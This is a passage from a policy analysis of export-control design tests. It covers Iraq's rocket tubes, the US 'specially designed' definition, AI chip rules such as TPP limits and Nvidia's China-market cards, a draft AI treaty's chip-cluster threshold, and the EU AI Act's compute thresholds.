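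The weight limit had a weaker basis. The committee's head told the group that one aim was to return to the Italian design, but the committee's limits were four to five times tighter than the Italian ones. He blamed the rockets' inaccuracy on misaligned parts, while others blamed differences in weight. According to one account, the committee never analyzed the problem in detail and assumed that tighter specifications would help. According to another, members tightened the specifications to look effective.

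Iraq later showed that the rockets did not need such precise tubes. In 2002 a factory began making about 50 tubes a day on flow-forming machines. These tubes were made to looser limits, as the table shows, but rockets built from them passed flight tests late that year, and the army approved them in January 2003. Iraq still kept asking a company in Syria for tubes made to the strict specification, and was negotiating for them when the war began.

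The CIA had therefore been right that Iraq was asking for more precision than its rockets required, but wrong to treat the excess as evidence of a centrifuge. The survey group found reasons for the excess inside Iraq's arms industry, which an analyst abroad could miss even with exact measurements of the tubes. Managers feared the minister in charge, and the government could make individuals pay for failed projects. One factory reportedly needed tubes whose walls were even to within 0.1 millimeters, but asked for 0.05 so that they would be sure to pass military inspection after machining.

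The survey group judged that the remaining inconsistencies were not enough to show a nuclear purpose. A foreign government reported in 2004 that someone had asked a supplier about tubes 84 millimeters across, which would not fit the rocket launcher, but the group could not confirm a link to Iraq. The group also noted that Iraq already owned 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminum shafts, 120 millimeters across, from which it could have made larger tubes if it wanted to resume centrifuge work.

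The export controls may have affected the rocket program too. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of arms production, claimed that after the seizure in Jordan he ordered engineers to find another metal strong enough for the rockets but not subject to nuclear controls. The head of the rocket company denied receiving such an order, and a purchasing fax from 2003 still specified the controlled alloy. The company did look into steel, but steel tubes were too heavy.

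## How United States law defines "specially designed"

The Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and some military ones, define "specially designed" through a series of yes-or-no questions. Exporters normally answer these themselves and then work out whether they need a license. Since October 2013, US law has relied on the files that exporters usually have for their own products. These are similar to the rocket engineers' drawings and committee minutes that inspectors had when they worked out what Iraq's tubes were for.

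The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, wrote its definition of "specially designed" for its whole control list. Most goods on that list are unrelated to uranium, but the bureau faced the same problem as the nuclear suppliers and defined its term in much more detail.

### Why the bureau wrote a definition

Before 2013, "specially designed" appeared throughout the Commerce Control List, but the regulations defined it only for missile technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), exporters of other items had to look up a 2004 appeals court ruling, *United States v. Lachman*. Some companies asked the government to classify their products, and others made their own subjective judgments.

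Those judgments varied widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which contains the final rule, reports that some companies applied the missile definition to everything they sold. Others thought a part was not controlled if it performed like an uncontrolled one, even if they had modified it. Many treated a part as specially designed if they had reshaped it even slightly for a controlled product. Companies selling similar goods therefore faced different burdens, much as supplier countries had before the Zangger Committee wrote its list.

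Some exporters replied that the phrase already had a natural, easily understood meaning. Two cited the minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the Western export control committee of the Cold War, to argue that the phrase covered only items with no other use. The bureau answered that the phrase had no natural meaning, since interpretations of it varied, and that a rule based on exclusive use would not protect national security. Under such a rule, a seller could presumably escape control by finding one customer with a harmless use for the item.

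The bureau also needed the phrase for a larger reform that moved many military parts from the State Department's munitions list to its own list. The munitions list had covered any part specifically designed or modified for certain equipment. Naming each part instead would have taken years, and many changes would have needed approval from the international supplier groups. The bureau asked whether naming each part was feasible and received four comments, two of them doubtful.

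One goal of the first draft, in July 2011, was that nobody applying the rule would have to "divine the intentions of the original designer". But exporters pointed out that if intentions were ignored, a part's first use could determine its status. For example, an ordinary switch would become specially designed for military aircraft if an aircraft maker happened to buy it first. In 2012 the bureau brought intentions back, but only as a reason to exempt a part.

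### What the definition covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that an exporter needs the definition only when a list entry uses the phrase "specially designed". The entry for bellows-sealed valves, for example, does not use the phrase but specifies a size, a type of seal and a material. An exporter can check a valve against those criteria without considering why it was designed.

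When an entry does use "specially designed", an item can meet the definition in two ways under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, as in force in August 2026. The first is that the item's development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the entry.

The bureau illustrates this with a garage door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. Somebody could use an opener's coded signal to trigger a bomb, but the opener has a short range and relatively simple coding. A device with a longer range, coding that better resists interference, and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the condition.

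The condition is easier to apply to something that has only one effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), a rule that updated the nuclear dual-use entries, added controls on software and encryption keys specially designed to unlock the performance of frequency changers. Suppose a manufacturer uses software to hold a changer at 500 hertz, below the 600-hertz limit, and later sends the buyer a code that removes the restriction. The code's purpose is obvious because it does nothing else. The changer would have passed inspection at the border, so applying a design test to the code closes a gap in the parameter test.

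Most parts are less obvious, and the bureau thought a "peculiarly responsible" test would leave too much room for subjective judgment about them. It wanted a definition that ten people with the same facts would apply the same way. The second condition therefore covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" an item described on the Commerce or munitions list. The 2012 proposal had covered a part only if the larger item needed it to function as designed. Commenters asked whether this test covered the airbags in a military vehicle, and the bureau dropped the requirement.

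The result is simple but covers a great deal, down to the screws. The bureau calls its approach "catch and release": it starts with a very broad definition and then exempts whatever does not deserve control. A part needs to meet only one of these six grounds for exemption:

| Ground for exemption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The government has formally classified the part under an entry that does not use the phrase, or as unlisted | The government's decision |
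| It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder | The part itself |
| It matches a part used in an ordinary product that is or was in production | A comparison of the parts, and proof of production |
| Its developer knew it would be for both listed and ordinary products | Records from its development |
| Its developer meant it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind | Records from its development |
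| Its developer knew it would be only for ordinary products | Records from its development |

"Ordinary" means that the product is not on either list or that the Commerce list controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, a lower level of control. The exemptions apply only to parts, accessories and software. A complete machine or a material that meets the "peculiarly responsible" condition cannot be exempted, so its status still depends on the judgment that the bureau distrusted.

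To qualify as a match, a part must have the same function and performance as the one in the ordinary product. Its shape may differ only as needed to make it fit. In the bureau's example, a company designed a radiator in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles, and a manufacturer later put it into a fire truck. Once the truck was in production, the radiator no longer counted as specially designed for military vehicles, even though the company had designed it for them. The bureau reasoned that a part in wide commercial use no longer deserves control, and that the government can list by name any such part that still does.

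The State Department uses a parallel definition for military goods, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*.

### One part through every step

The 2014 nuclear update also added ion exchange systems specially designed to separate lithium isotopes, and specially designed parts for them. Reactors can turn lithium-6 into tritium, which thermonuclear weapons use. Ion exchange columns have harmless uses too, such as softening water.

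Suppose a company develops a distributor, a perforated plate that spreads liquid evenly over the resin in such a column, with two customers in mind. One is building a listed lithium system, and the other is still developing an industrial water softener that is on neither list. A marketing plan and two contracts from the design period name both uses. The table applies the definition to the plate, first with those documents and then as if the company had lost them.

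| Question | With the records | Without the records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list entry use the phrase for parts? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the plate peculiarly responsible for separating lithium? | Probably not, because the resin does that | Probably not |
| Is it a part for use in a listed item? | Yes, so it needs an exemption | Yes, so it needs an exemption |
| Has the government classified it? | No | No |
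| Is it a fastener or similar hardware? | No | No |
| Does it match a part in an ordinary product in production? | No, because the softener is still in development | No |
| Did the company develop it for both listed and ordinary products? | Yes | The company cannot prove it |
| Did it develop the plate for general use? | No, it had two particular products in mind | No |
| Did it develop the plate only for ordinary products? | No | No |
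| Result | Not specially designed | Specially designed |

The plate is specially designed because the company lacks the records. With them, the company could have stopped the analysis as soon as it found an exemption, even though the plate and its history would be the same.

The answer can change again if the softener goes into production a year later with this plate inside. The plate then matches a part in an ordinary product, so the company no longer needs the development records. It can trim the plate's rim to fit a narrower lithium column and keep the exemption. But if the lithium customer wants the holes redrilled for a more even flow, the plate's performance changes, and the match with the softener's plate no longer exempts it. This limit on alterations covers much of what the words "or prepared" cover in the treaty phrase, and it gives an exporter a clearer idea of how much alteration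 is too much.

An exempt plate may still need a license, because separate end-use and end-user controls can apply to any item subject to the regulations. The company therefore could not ignore what it knew about a customer's weapons program.

### Who has to prove what

In 1984 a Dutch court let Van Doorne's Transmissie escape punishment because nobody had proved that its steel tubes were developed specifically for centrifuges. Under a rule like the American one, a lack of proof could have counted against the company. Once the tubes counted as parts for use in a listed centrifuge, Van Doorne would have had to qualify for an exemption. It might have pointed to an ordinary product that contained the same tube, but it was still developing its vehicle transmission. Otherwise it would have needed records showing that it developed the tubes for another purpose.

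The bureau acknowledged that its rule was "a more aggressive control stance than many perceive" the earlier one to have been, and that the number of items treated as specially designed might increase. ION, a maker of seismic survey equipment, had objected that the 2012 proposal would lead to stricter controls on goods already on the Commerce list. The law firm Orrick called the final provision "elaborate and unnatural" in *U.S. Government Begins Implementing Export Control Reforms* (2013), and noted how long and complex the new regulations were for a reform meant to simplify things. The bureau later offered exporters an online questionnaire, the *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, which makes the steps easier to follow, though a company still needs the facts to answer the questions.

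An exporter must show a part's purpose with documents written during its development. These may include early design papers, marketing plans, contracts and declarations in patent applications, and "in their totality" they must support the exemption. An exporter that relies on them must keep them. The bureau hoped this would encourage companies to keep such papers for the life of a product.

Commenters objected that nobody may know the history of a part that is decades old. The bureau replied that an ordinary part would probably have ended up in an ordinary product by then, so its owner could use the production exemption. That answer works for a popular radiator, but not for a part made for a civilian machine that never reached production. The maker of that part would have to ask the government for an exemption, which the Commerce, State and Defense departments must all approve.

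Records can also be misleading. A company that knows the rule can mention a civilian product in its first marketing plan, whether or not it expects to sell one. The final text makes this harder than the 2012 proposal did, because it requires the developer to have had "knowledge" of the ordinary use, not merely a reasonable expectation of it. An investigator can compare the plan with the contracts, but companies classify their own goods, so an official may never see these records. The production exemption is harder to claim falsely because it requires a real product, although the definition sets no minimum number of units.

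Some exporters never had the records. A foreign valve manufacturer, for example, may refuse to share its design papers and contracts with an American dealer who resells its valves. The definition makes no exception for records held abroad, so the dealer has to either rely on an exemption that doesn't require them or treat the valve as specially designed.

The definition partly settles whose purpose counts, a question the nuclear lists leave open. Its records-based exemptions depend on what the developer knew. If a customer orders centrifuge tubes but tells the manufacturer they are film rollers, the manufacturer's good-faith records will support an exemption, and the government has to catch the sale through its end-use controls.

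### Why centrifuge parts follow other rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency from Commerce, licenses exports of reactors, nuclear material and enrichment equipment under its own regulations, 10 CFR Part 110. These regulations keep the treaty phrase "especially designed or prepared" (EDP), so Commerce's definition does not determine whether a rotor tube is EDP. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012), a report for the American nuclear industry, describes the commission's list of reactor equipment as illustrative and close to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. The commission appears to explain EDP through such lists, without a procedure like Commerce's.

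Commerce's 2014 rule blurs the difference between the two phrases. It describes pumps and other equipment under the commission's authority as "specially designed" or prepared, with quotation marks around the first two words. Commerce's definition applies to terms as its own regulations use them, so it does not govern the treaty phrase, but the quotation marks might suggest that it does, because Commerce uses them for terms that it defines. The wording may be a drafting habit, since in 2012 the bureau had proposed putting quotation marks around "specially designed" wherever it occurred in the control list.

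The two phrases could lead to different results for the same part. Suppose an engineer designs a magnet for a centrifuge bearing, and years later a manufacturer starts using it in an ordinary vacuum pump. Commerce's approach would exempt the magnet because of its use in the pump, but a government applying the treaty phrase could reasonably say that the magnet is still especially designed for centrifuges, because the later use does not change why the engineer designed it.

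In the United States, the design test can therefore decide which agency licenses an export. Commerce licenses certain bellows-sealed vacuum pumps based on their flow rate, pressure ratio and materials, but the commission licenses vacuum pumps that are EDP for separating uranium isotopes. For some plasma equipment, the agency depends instead on what the equipment can do. Commerce licenses equipment for separating lithium isotopes, but if the equipment is also directly applicable to uranium, the commission licenses it.

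Other suppliers have simpler arrangements. Glasgow and colleagues found that Russia, Japan, South Korea and France all had control lists that mirrored the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, and that most of the four had a single licensing agency. In Japan, for example, one ministry handled all export licenses, so a company would know where to apply even if it was unsure whether its pump was EDP.

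## AI chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The general definition of "specially designed" from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on what a developer knew and wrote down. For AI chips, BIS wrote a much shorter purpose test and combined it with speed limits. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List covers fast processors, but the entry has exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", unless they exceed a certain speed, since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect in November 2023.

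The exemption exists because gaming and AI use similar hardware. A graphics processor draws a scene by applying the same simple arithmetic to many numbers at once, and training an AI model requires the same kind of arithmetic. Companies usually train models in data centers, which house thousands of connected chips. The bureau wanted to keep China from training advanced models with military uses, but it had much less reason to restrict graphics cards for home gaming.

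### How the entry measures speed

Most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Many chips can do this twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for the difference:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the operation. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. An exporter can therefore multiply the manufacturer's published speed by the bit length, and must use the bit length that gives the highest result.

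The first version of the entry, from October 2022, measured performance in trillions of operations per second but did not define an operation. Commenters told the bureau that the industry had no consistent definition, and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, which shows that a parameter test needs clear measuring instructions to be objective.

The 2023 revision also added a limit on performance density (PD), which is TPP divided by the area A of the chip's silicon in square millimeters:

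PD = TPP / A

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density limit so that buyers could not match a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. Cutting a chip's design in half halves both its TPP and its area, so its density stays the same. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the area includes memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor but not separate stacks of memory chips. It also excludes silicon made with older, flat transistors, which keeps a designer from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon to the package.

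The table shows the limits for data center chips. A chip is covered if it meets both conditions in any row.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centers is exempt as long as it is below the limit of 4,800, whatever its density.

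### Three chips

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, makes all three chips in the next table. The H100 is a data center chip. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, and the RTX 4090 D is a slower version that Nvidia introduced in China at the end of 2023. The speeds and areas are Nvidia's published figures. The speeds exclude a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed.

| | H100 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
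|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 660.6 | 588.3 |
| Silicon area (square mm) | 814 | 608.5 | 608.5 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 5,285 | 4,706 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Result for a sale to China under the 2023 rule | License needed | Seller must notify the bureau, which may require a license | Exempt |
| What decides | Speed, then purpose | Speed, then purpose | Purpose |

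The H100 is fast enough to fall under the entry however Nvidia describes it. A chip's purpose still matters, because the 2023 rule created a license exception for gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter could notify the bureau of a planned sale to China and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the sale needed a license. The RTX 4090 qualified for this procedure, but the H100 did not.

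Whether the RTX 4090 D is controlled depends entirely on the purpose test. Its density is well above 5.92, so it would fall under 3A090.a, along with the H100, if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centers. Nvidia made the card 11 percent slower than the RTX 4090, which brought it below 4,800, where the exemption for non-data-center chips applies.

The slower card is still useful for AI. Nine of them match eight of the originals in total TPP. The limit therefore raises a buyer's costs slightly, although connecting more cards also takes more space, power and programming effort.

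### What counts as designing or marketing

The bureau said it created the exemption to keep the expanded limits from gradually covering more chips made for other purposes. Gaming chips get faster every few years, so a fixed limit on density would eventually have covered ordinary ones. The nuclear lists contain no equivalent of "marketed". The likely advantage of including it is that officials can check advertisements and product pages, whereas evidence of the designer's intentions is in private files. A company that sells a chip to data center operators also cannot avoid the control by saying that its engineers designed the chip for gamers.

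Exporters using the notification procedure had to send a data sheet or other document showing how the chip was designed and marketed. Such a document is easier to provide than the contracts and design papers that the general definition may require. The seller writes the data sheet and can leave out any mention of servers. But a company that hides its chip's purpose may lose customers, because most data center operators want technical support, a warranty and proof that a product works in their racks. Sellers of reactor pumps similarly have a commercial reason to produce the certificate used as evidence.

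"Designed" is harder to apply. Nvidia uses the same silicon design, AD102, in the RTX 4090 and in data center products such as the L40S. If "designed" refers to the silicon, Nvidia designed it for both markets, so the RTX 4090 D arguably loses its exemption. If it refers to the finished product, with some circuits switched off and a particular board and cooler, the RTX 4090 D is a gaming card. The second reading fits the bureau's aim better, because the first would cover many gaming cards that share a silicon design with a server product.

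It is also unclear whose marketing counts. Nvidia's license for its gaming software has long prohibited most use in data centers, which supports its claim that the cards are for gaming. But a reseller may advertise the same cards for AI servers. If the reseller's marketing counted, it could change the status of a product that Nvidia had already shipped.

### Redesigned chips and refitted cards

Nvidia had already redesigned its chips once. The 2022 entry covered a data center chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the originals' arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The bureau concluded that chips the 2022 entry didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, and rewrote the entry.

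Nvidia then made the H20 for Chinese data centers. Its published speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its density is only 2.9 because it has as much silicon as the H100 but much of its arithmetic capacity is unavailable. The purpose test alone would have controlled the H20, which was plainly a data center chip, but its TPP and density were too low for the entry to cover it.

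TPP also understated what the H20 could do. When a trained model writes text, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the H20 needed a license anyway. That summer the government said it would grant licenses.

Buyers also modified the hardware. Press reports from late 2023 described Chinese workshops that removed the processor and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards and mounted them on slimmer boards with coolers suited to servers. Later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24, so each card could hold a larger AI model.

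A gaming card refitted with a new cooler and extra memory is "prepared" for AI in the ordinary sense of the treaty phrase. The cooler lets an operator pack cards close together in a server, and a gamer has little use for the extra memory. An inspector can see both changes, so the refitted card is better evidence of purpose than most of the disputed nuclear goods were.

However, the cards are usually refitted after export, so the exporting government can inspect only the original card, which was prepared only for games. The same problem arose with the steel forgings that Iraq planned to machine at home. A control on prepared cards would help if the workshop later exported them and its own government wanted to stop the sale.

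A buyer can also use a gaming card for AI by changing only its software, whereas steel tubes need precise machining before they can serve as centrifuge rotors. A court might decide that installing AI software prepares the card, but the same reasoning would cover a student who downloads a small model. If installing software does not count as preparation, even a room full of unmodified gaming cards training a model would not count as prepared for AI.

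### Industry's objections

Chip companies have asked for fewer, clearer rules. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked the bureau to replace "specially designed" with technical parameters throughout the new entries. The bureau refused, saying the phrase was needed "to define the intended scope of the control". Other commenters complained that few people could understand the rules, and that smaller companies would either break them by accident or stop harmless sales to be safe.

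In *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the complaint about complexity. It asked for a right of appeal for exporters who notify the bureau of a sale and are told they need a license. It also asked the bureau to publish, by product type, the licenses it grants, because companies could learn what their competitors were allowed to sell only through rumors and market research. The purpose test determined which procedure applied to a chip, but the bureau's decisions also depended on the buyer, the use and the quantity, so it declined to list the chips eligible for the notification procedure.

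The association's main economic argument was that controls on slower chips give foreign competitors a reason to invest. When controls cover only the fastest chips, it said, a competitor needs huge investments to win a fairly small market. Controls on slower chips give that competitor a larger market. It added that some foreign customers were avoiding American parts altogether, even when the rules did not affect them.

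The association represents companies that lose sales under these rules, and in 2022 China accounted for 35 percent of American chip sales. Its argument still supports exempting gaming chips, where the market is large and controls add less security. The argument is weaker for data center chips such as the H20, which the bureau has more reason to restrict.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere and would also have controlled some AI models. In May the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

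Another rule from January 2025 covers factories that make chips from other companies' designs. Such a factory may not know how its customer will market the finished chip, just as the Swiss forge did not know what Iraq would make from its forgings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) promised these manufacturers "objective, bright-line rules", and they must now presume that certain advanced processors fall under 3A090.a. Because the exemption for gaming chips takes them out of 3A090 entirely, the presumption in effect treats an unknown chip as a data center chip. The ways to overcome it involve approved or authorized chip designers, or approved packaging companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), so the factory considers who designed or packaged the chip instead of judging its purpose.

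Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licenses to sell advanced data center chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case when the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, just below both limits.

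Applicants must also meet conditions that have nothing to do with the chip's design:

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

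President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take a 25 percent fee on these sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

A laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not whether it was designed for gaming. The limits are also far higher than those of 2023. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, three times that of the RTX 4090. The government had changed its mind about how much computing power China could buy, and it could carry out the new policy by changing the numbers. It could not adjust a purpose test in this way, because a chip designed for data centers remains one whatever the policy.

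Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad without importing them. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the rule that has addressed this since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the center provides enough computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licenses for shipments to several more countries.

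The limit is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator can reach it at one site or across "linked data centers" that share work (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The requirement applies when a party knows about the use. A center that changes customers may need permission for chips it already has. Because this is an end-use test with a size limit, the seller needs to know about the center's customers and their owners.

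Whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centers can still affect whether an exporter needs a license, because the November rule applies to chips in entry 3A090. For example, about 2,550 RTX 4090 D cards have a combined TPP of 12 million. If refitting them for servers ends their exemption as gaming cards, an exporter would need a license under this rule to send them to a foreign data center serving Chinese companies. If they remain exempt, the rule would not require one.

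The rule also has an exemption based on how the chips are used. According to The Vanguard USA, "commercial recommender systems", such as those online stores use to suggest products, need no license. An operator could run such a system during the day and train a different kind of model on the same chips at night. Officials would need the center's records to find out, since the chips would look the same.

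### Hardware in a draft AI treaty

The American rules regulate sales, but an AI treaty might also limit what countries and companies can own. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, governments would find the AI chips on their territory and move them to monitored facilities, and other countries would verify this.

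The draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of AI chips whose total effective computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, whether or not the chips are networked. That is a total TPP of about 253,000, and the American limit for foreign data centers is 47 times as high. The limits differ because the American rule is meant to keep certain customers from renting large amounts of computing power, while the draft treaty is meant to account for nearly all AI computing power.

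A size limit avoids some of the problems with the American entry. It applies whether or not a company bought its chips for AI, and regardless of how the seller advertised them. Owners gain little by making each chip slightly slower, because inspectors count the total capacity. A government can also apply the limit to chips that crossed its border years ago.

Inspectors have to decide which chips to count before they can calculate a total. Suppose an internet café has 50 gaming computers, each with an RTX 4090, for a combined TPP of about 264,000, which is above the limit. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the café may need international monitoring. If they don't, a company could fill a warehouse with refitted gaming cards and stay outside the treaty. The word "effective" might let inspectors reduce the café's total, because its computers are poorly connected and could not train a large model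 efficiently. Inspectors would then need an agreed method for the reduction that accounts for how easily someone could move the cards into servers.

The limit also requires a rule for which chips to count together. A company could put 15 H100s in each of ten buildings. The draft's phrase "any set of AI chips" is broad enough to cover all 150, but read literally, it could also combine the chips of ten unrelated companies. The rule could group chips by common ownership or, as in the American test, by whether data centers share work.

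### An EDP clause for AI chips

A treaty could instead copy the nuclear approach and define the chips by their design. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any law or draft treaty.

> **Illustrative clause.** Integrated circuits with a TPP of 1,600 or more that are especially designed or prepared for training or running AI models in data centers, and boards and servers that contain them.
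>
> **Note 1.** A circuit is "prepared" if anyone has changed its board, cooling, memory or built-in software to suit it to that use.
>
> **Note 2.** Signs that a circuit is especially designed for that use include fast links for joining several circuits, stacked memory in the same package, cooling that relies on a server's fans, and sales mainly to data center operators.

The clause includes boards and servers because otherwise a seller could avoid it by installing the chip before shipping. One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that entry 4A090, which covers computers that contain 3A090 chips, could bring a civilian product under control because of a single chip inside it. The bureau kept that control to prevent evasion.

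The clause classifies the chips described above sensibly. It covers the H100 and also the H20, which the 2023 limits did not cover. Nvidia could not have exempted the H20 from the clause by making it slightly slower. The clause leaves out the RTX 4090 and RTX 4090 D until someone refits them. Other hardware is harder to classify.

A server's main processor runs databases, websites and almost any other program. Some recent models also have circuits designed to speed up AI arithmetic, and the clause does not make clear whether those circuits are enough to cover a processor designed as a whole for general use. Even AI chips like the H100 are useful for weather forecasts and engineering simulations, so a manufacturer could call them scientific processors. The clause covers almost nothing if "especially" means "only", but it covers many ordinary servers if the word means "among other things".

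Some chips are built mainly for inference, which means running a trained model. The clause covers them because it includes "running". Drafters who want a treaty to cover only the creation of new models might drop that word to spare companies that run translation services or chatbots. Manufacturers would then have a reason to describe every chip as an inference chip, and many chips can do both jobs. Officials could look at features that matter more for training, such as fast links between chips, but running large models also requires many connected chips.

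The clause leaves out network switches, the devices that pass data between chips, because they are not designed to do AI arithmetic. The bureau took a similar position in 2023, when it said its controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. Yet a design test could work well for some switches, such as Nvidia's NVLink switches, which connect its own data center processors at very high speed. Few customers would want one for anything else, so an inspector could identify it as easily as a centrifuge bellows. An ordinary Ethernet switch would be as hard to judge as a vacuum valve, because the same model can serve an AI cluster or a bank.

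The plans for a complete cluster reveal more than its individual parts do, because they show how many chips it has, how they connect, and how much power and cooling they need. The Zangger Committee's warning about heavy water plants also applies to clusters, because items that are not individually EDP can form a system that is. The illustrative clause would not cover a cluster assembled from uncontrolled gaming cards, and an export rule might never apply to any cluster, because nobody ships a finished one across a border. A treaty would need a separate entry for clusters, probably with a size limit like the one in MIRI's draft. Even then, the design may not show what a cluster is for. A weather service and an AI company can order the same racks of processors with the same network, so an inspector would have to find out what the machines are computing to tell them apart.

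## Whether a training run can be defined by its purpose

A law or treaty that regulates the computation itself, and not the hardware, has to describe which training runs it covers.

In a training run, chips process a large set of examples and repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training a large language model starts with pre-training on broad data, which builds the model's general abilities. Developers then adapt the model in shorter runs, called fine-tuning.

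Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for language models is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran at 40 percent of their published 16-bit speed, they would need about three days for 10²³ operations, nearly ten months for 10²⁵ and eight years for 10²⁶.

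### Europe's definition by ability

The European Union's AI Act uses a capability test, which defines a general-purpose AI model by what the finished model can do, whatever its developer intended. Such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can become part of many different products. The Act's *Recital 97* says the definition should be based on "key functional characteristics". The Zangger Committee's entry for complete reactors is similar, since it covers anything that can maintain a controlled chain reaction. But a chain reaction has a clear physical threshold, and no comparable threshold separates a narrow range of tasks from a wide one.

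The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of capabilities is not feasible. They instead treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The figure is only an indication, since the definition excludes a model that exceeds it but can do only a few things, and includes an unusually versatile model below it.

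The Commission's guidelines give examples of narrow models that transcribe speech, play chess or video games, sharpen images, or model the weather, each trained with 10²⁴ operations. Each falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model if its task is the only one it can do competently. The developer's aim doesn't settle the matter, although the guidelines describe each model as "trained specifically for" its task, which resembles a design test. If the transcription model could also answer legal questions and write software, it would be a general-purpose model regardless of what its developer intended.

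Purpose did influence the compute threshold. The Commission's draft proposed 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of its reference models below 10²³ only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover and raised the threshold to 10²³. Even so, the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above 10²³, and possibly another 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

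Stricter duties apply to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer can argue that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. Promising to add safeguards does not qualify a model for exemption.

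Regulators can't test a model's capabilities before it is trained. Compute is easier to know in advance, since a company has to reserve chips before it starts. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass 10²⁵ operations. These estimates are less precise than measuring a tube with a ruler. They need only be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment, so a run reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could use 1.17 × 10²⁵.

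### Where European law does look at purpose

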